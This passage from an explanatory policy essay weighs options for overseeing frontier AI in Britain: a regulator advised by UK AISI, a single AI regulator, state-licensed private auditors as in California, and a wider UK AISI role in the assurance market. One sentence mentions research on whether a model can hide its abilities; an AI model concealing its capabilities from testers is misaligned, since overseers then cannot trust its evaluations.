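A British law would also be difficult to apply to foreign companies. The committee itself says that most of the leading developers are in the US and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could ban the sale of untested models in Britain, but Anthropic wasn't offering Mythos 5.1 to anyone in Britain when UK AISI failed to get it, so a ban wouldn't have helped.

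#### A separate regulator that UK AISI advises

Besides access, the committee proposes a regulator, separate from UK AISI, that could require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause risky training, block a release or suspend a service, according to the Society for Computers & Law's summary. UK AISI would supply the evidence, ministers would decide which risks to accept, and the regulator would enforce those decisions.

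This proposal separates the findings from the rules more clearly than the others do. UK AISI wouldn't have to defend limits it hadn't set, and a company would know whom to challenge. The proposal would also provide a body that can act on an investigator's advice, which the aviation comparison lacks.

But rules could still fall behind the research, because three organisations would have to agree before a limit changed. UK AISI's scientists might also still have to do casework, because a new regulator without its own experts would need them to explain every disputed test. There could be many of these, since the committee wants developers to face reassessment whenever a system's abilities, safeguards or use change significantly. Companies might also treat a conversation with UK AISI as a conversation with the regulator, unless the law said clearly what information the two could share.

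#### A single regulator

In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for one independent body to oversee AI. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that the body would write codes of practice, set transparency requirements, punish companies and give people a central place to raise concerns. In the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, its chair, Alex Sobel, says the body should "set policy, monitor performance" and enforce the rules.

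The main benefit of a single body is that problems would be less likely to be left with no organisation responsible for them. Someone wrongly refused a loan by a chatbot would know where to complain, and the staff handling complaints could quickly tell those writing the codes. The body could also test systems before companies put them on the market and withdraw risky ones, according to Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*.

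These three lawyers worry that a single regulator would apply the same rules everywhere and know too little about hospitals or law firms. Computer Weekly reports that existing regulators told the committee they would prefer a body to coordinate them. The ICO said that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. Existing regulators may not want to lose work to a new body, but they have knowledge of their own fields that would take years to rebuild.

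A single regulator also carries the risks of combining research with rule-making. It would probably spend most of its first years on complaints about loans, hiring and facial recognition, because those already affect many people. Research on whether a model can hide its abilities would have to compete with that caseload. The Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign group, wants a watchdog that is independent of government and industry and answers to Parliament, according to MLex's *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026). Independence would protect the watchdog's findings from ministers, but it wouldn't reduce the caseload.

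The campaign group ControlAI wants to turn UK AISI into the regulator for frontier models. This would avoid competition for experts, and covering only frontier models would keep the caseload smaller. However, companies would have to disclose their weaknesses to a body that could punish them. ControlAI calls its proposed regulator "independent" but would leave it under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also wants AI companies to invest in Britain, a conflict of interest similar to the one Congress ended for nuclear power.

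People also disagree about timing. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* accepts that Britain may eventually need a regulator for frontier AI, but notes a debate about whether to create one while standards and the science of risk are still young. According to TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*, Sobel thinks that if Britain waits to see how such a fast-moving industry develops, it will notice the dangers too late.

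A government could reconcile the two views by creating a regulator now, with powers to see models and pause a release in an emergency, and setting detailed limits later. By October 2026, UK ministers had pledged stronger protections but hadn't promised such a regulator. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who objected that the pledges contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

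#### Private auditors under state control

California is trying to get AI systems tested without hiring hundreds of government scientists. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), two recently signed laws set up a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI systems for safety, and create a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

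On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that go further. If they are adopted, the state would set minimum standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. It could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to build its successors. The experts who advised on the recommendations include Rob Reich, a former senior adviser to the US institute, and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University.

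Hadfield has supported a version of this idea for years. In a 2023 paper, *Regulatory Markets*, she and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments decide what outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would take away the licence of any that failed to deliver the outcomes.

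This would take the casework away from public scientists but leave the decision about acceptable risk with the state, and competition might keep the methods up to date. Some companies seem comfortable with auditors too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, included auditing and independent evaluators in his principles for AI laws, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*.

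A company may choose a lenient auditor. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen checked Enron's books while also earning millions from it as a consultant, and Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding huge debts. An AI auditor that depends on three or four customers could be under more pressure to be lenient, because losing one might put it out of business. California's standards for independence may help, but having the state assign auditors to companies would help more.

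Private auditors wouldn't remove the need for a public institute either. Someone has to notice when an auditor's tests are too easy, which takes people who can run better ones. Auditors may also lack the secret knowledge needed to judge a model's advice on weapons. Public testers could repeat a sample of the audits, perhaps one in ten, without judging every model themselves.

#### A wider role in the assurance market

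Cavanaugh and Camilleri would leave enforcement as it is and have UK AISI help private testing companies grow. UK AISI would keep improving Inspect, its free testing software, and help decide what a firm must be able to do before it can test AI for critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service, which already certifies testing laboratories, would certify the firms that met those requirements.

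This would spread testing well beyond the few models that UK AISI can study, and most of it wouldn't depend on early access to American models. The government estimates that British AI assurance could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support. That figure is as much a target as a forecast, since the industry currently adds a little over £1 billion a year.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that UK AISI would need a wider mandate and could overstretch its technical staff. If most testing firms used Inspect, a flaw in it could affect all their results at once. UK AISI would be best placed to find the flaw but would also be embarrassed by it.

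Ministers would also be counting on the industry for jobs and exports. UK AISI might find that many of the certified firms did poor work, just as the government was trying to sell their services abroad. The institute could publish that result more easily if someone else were responsible for promoting the industry.
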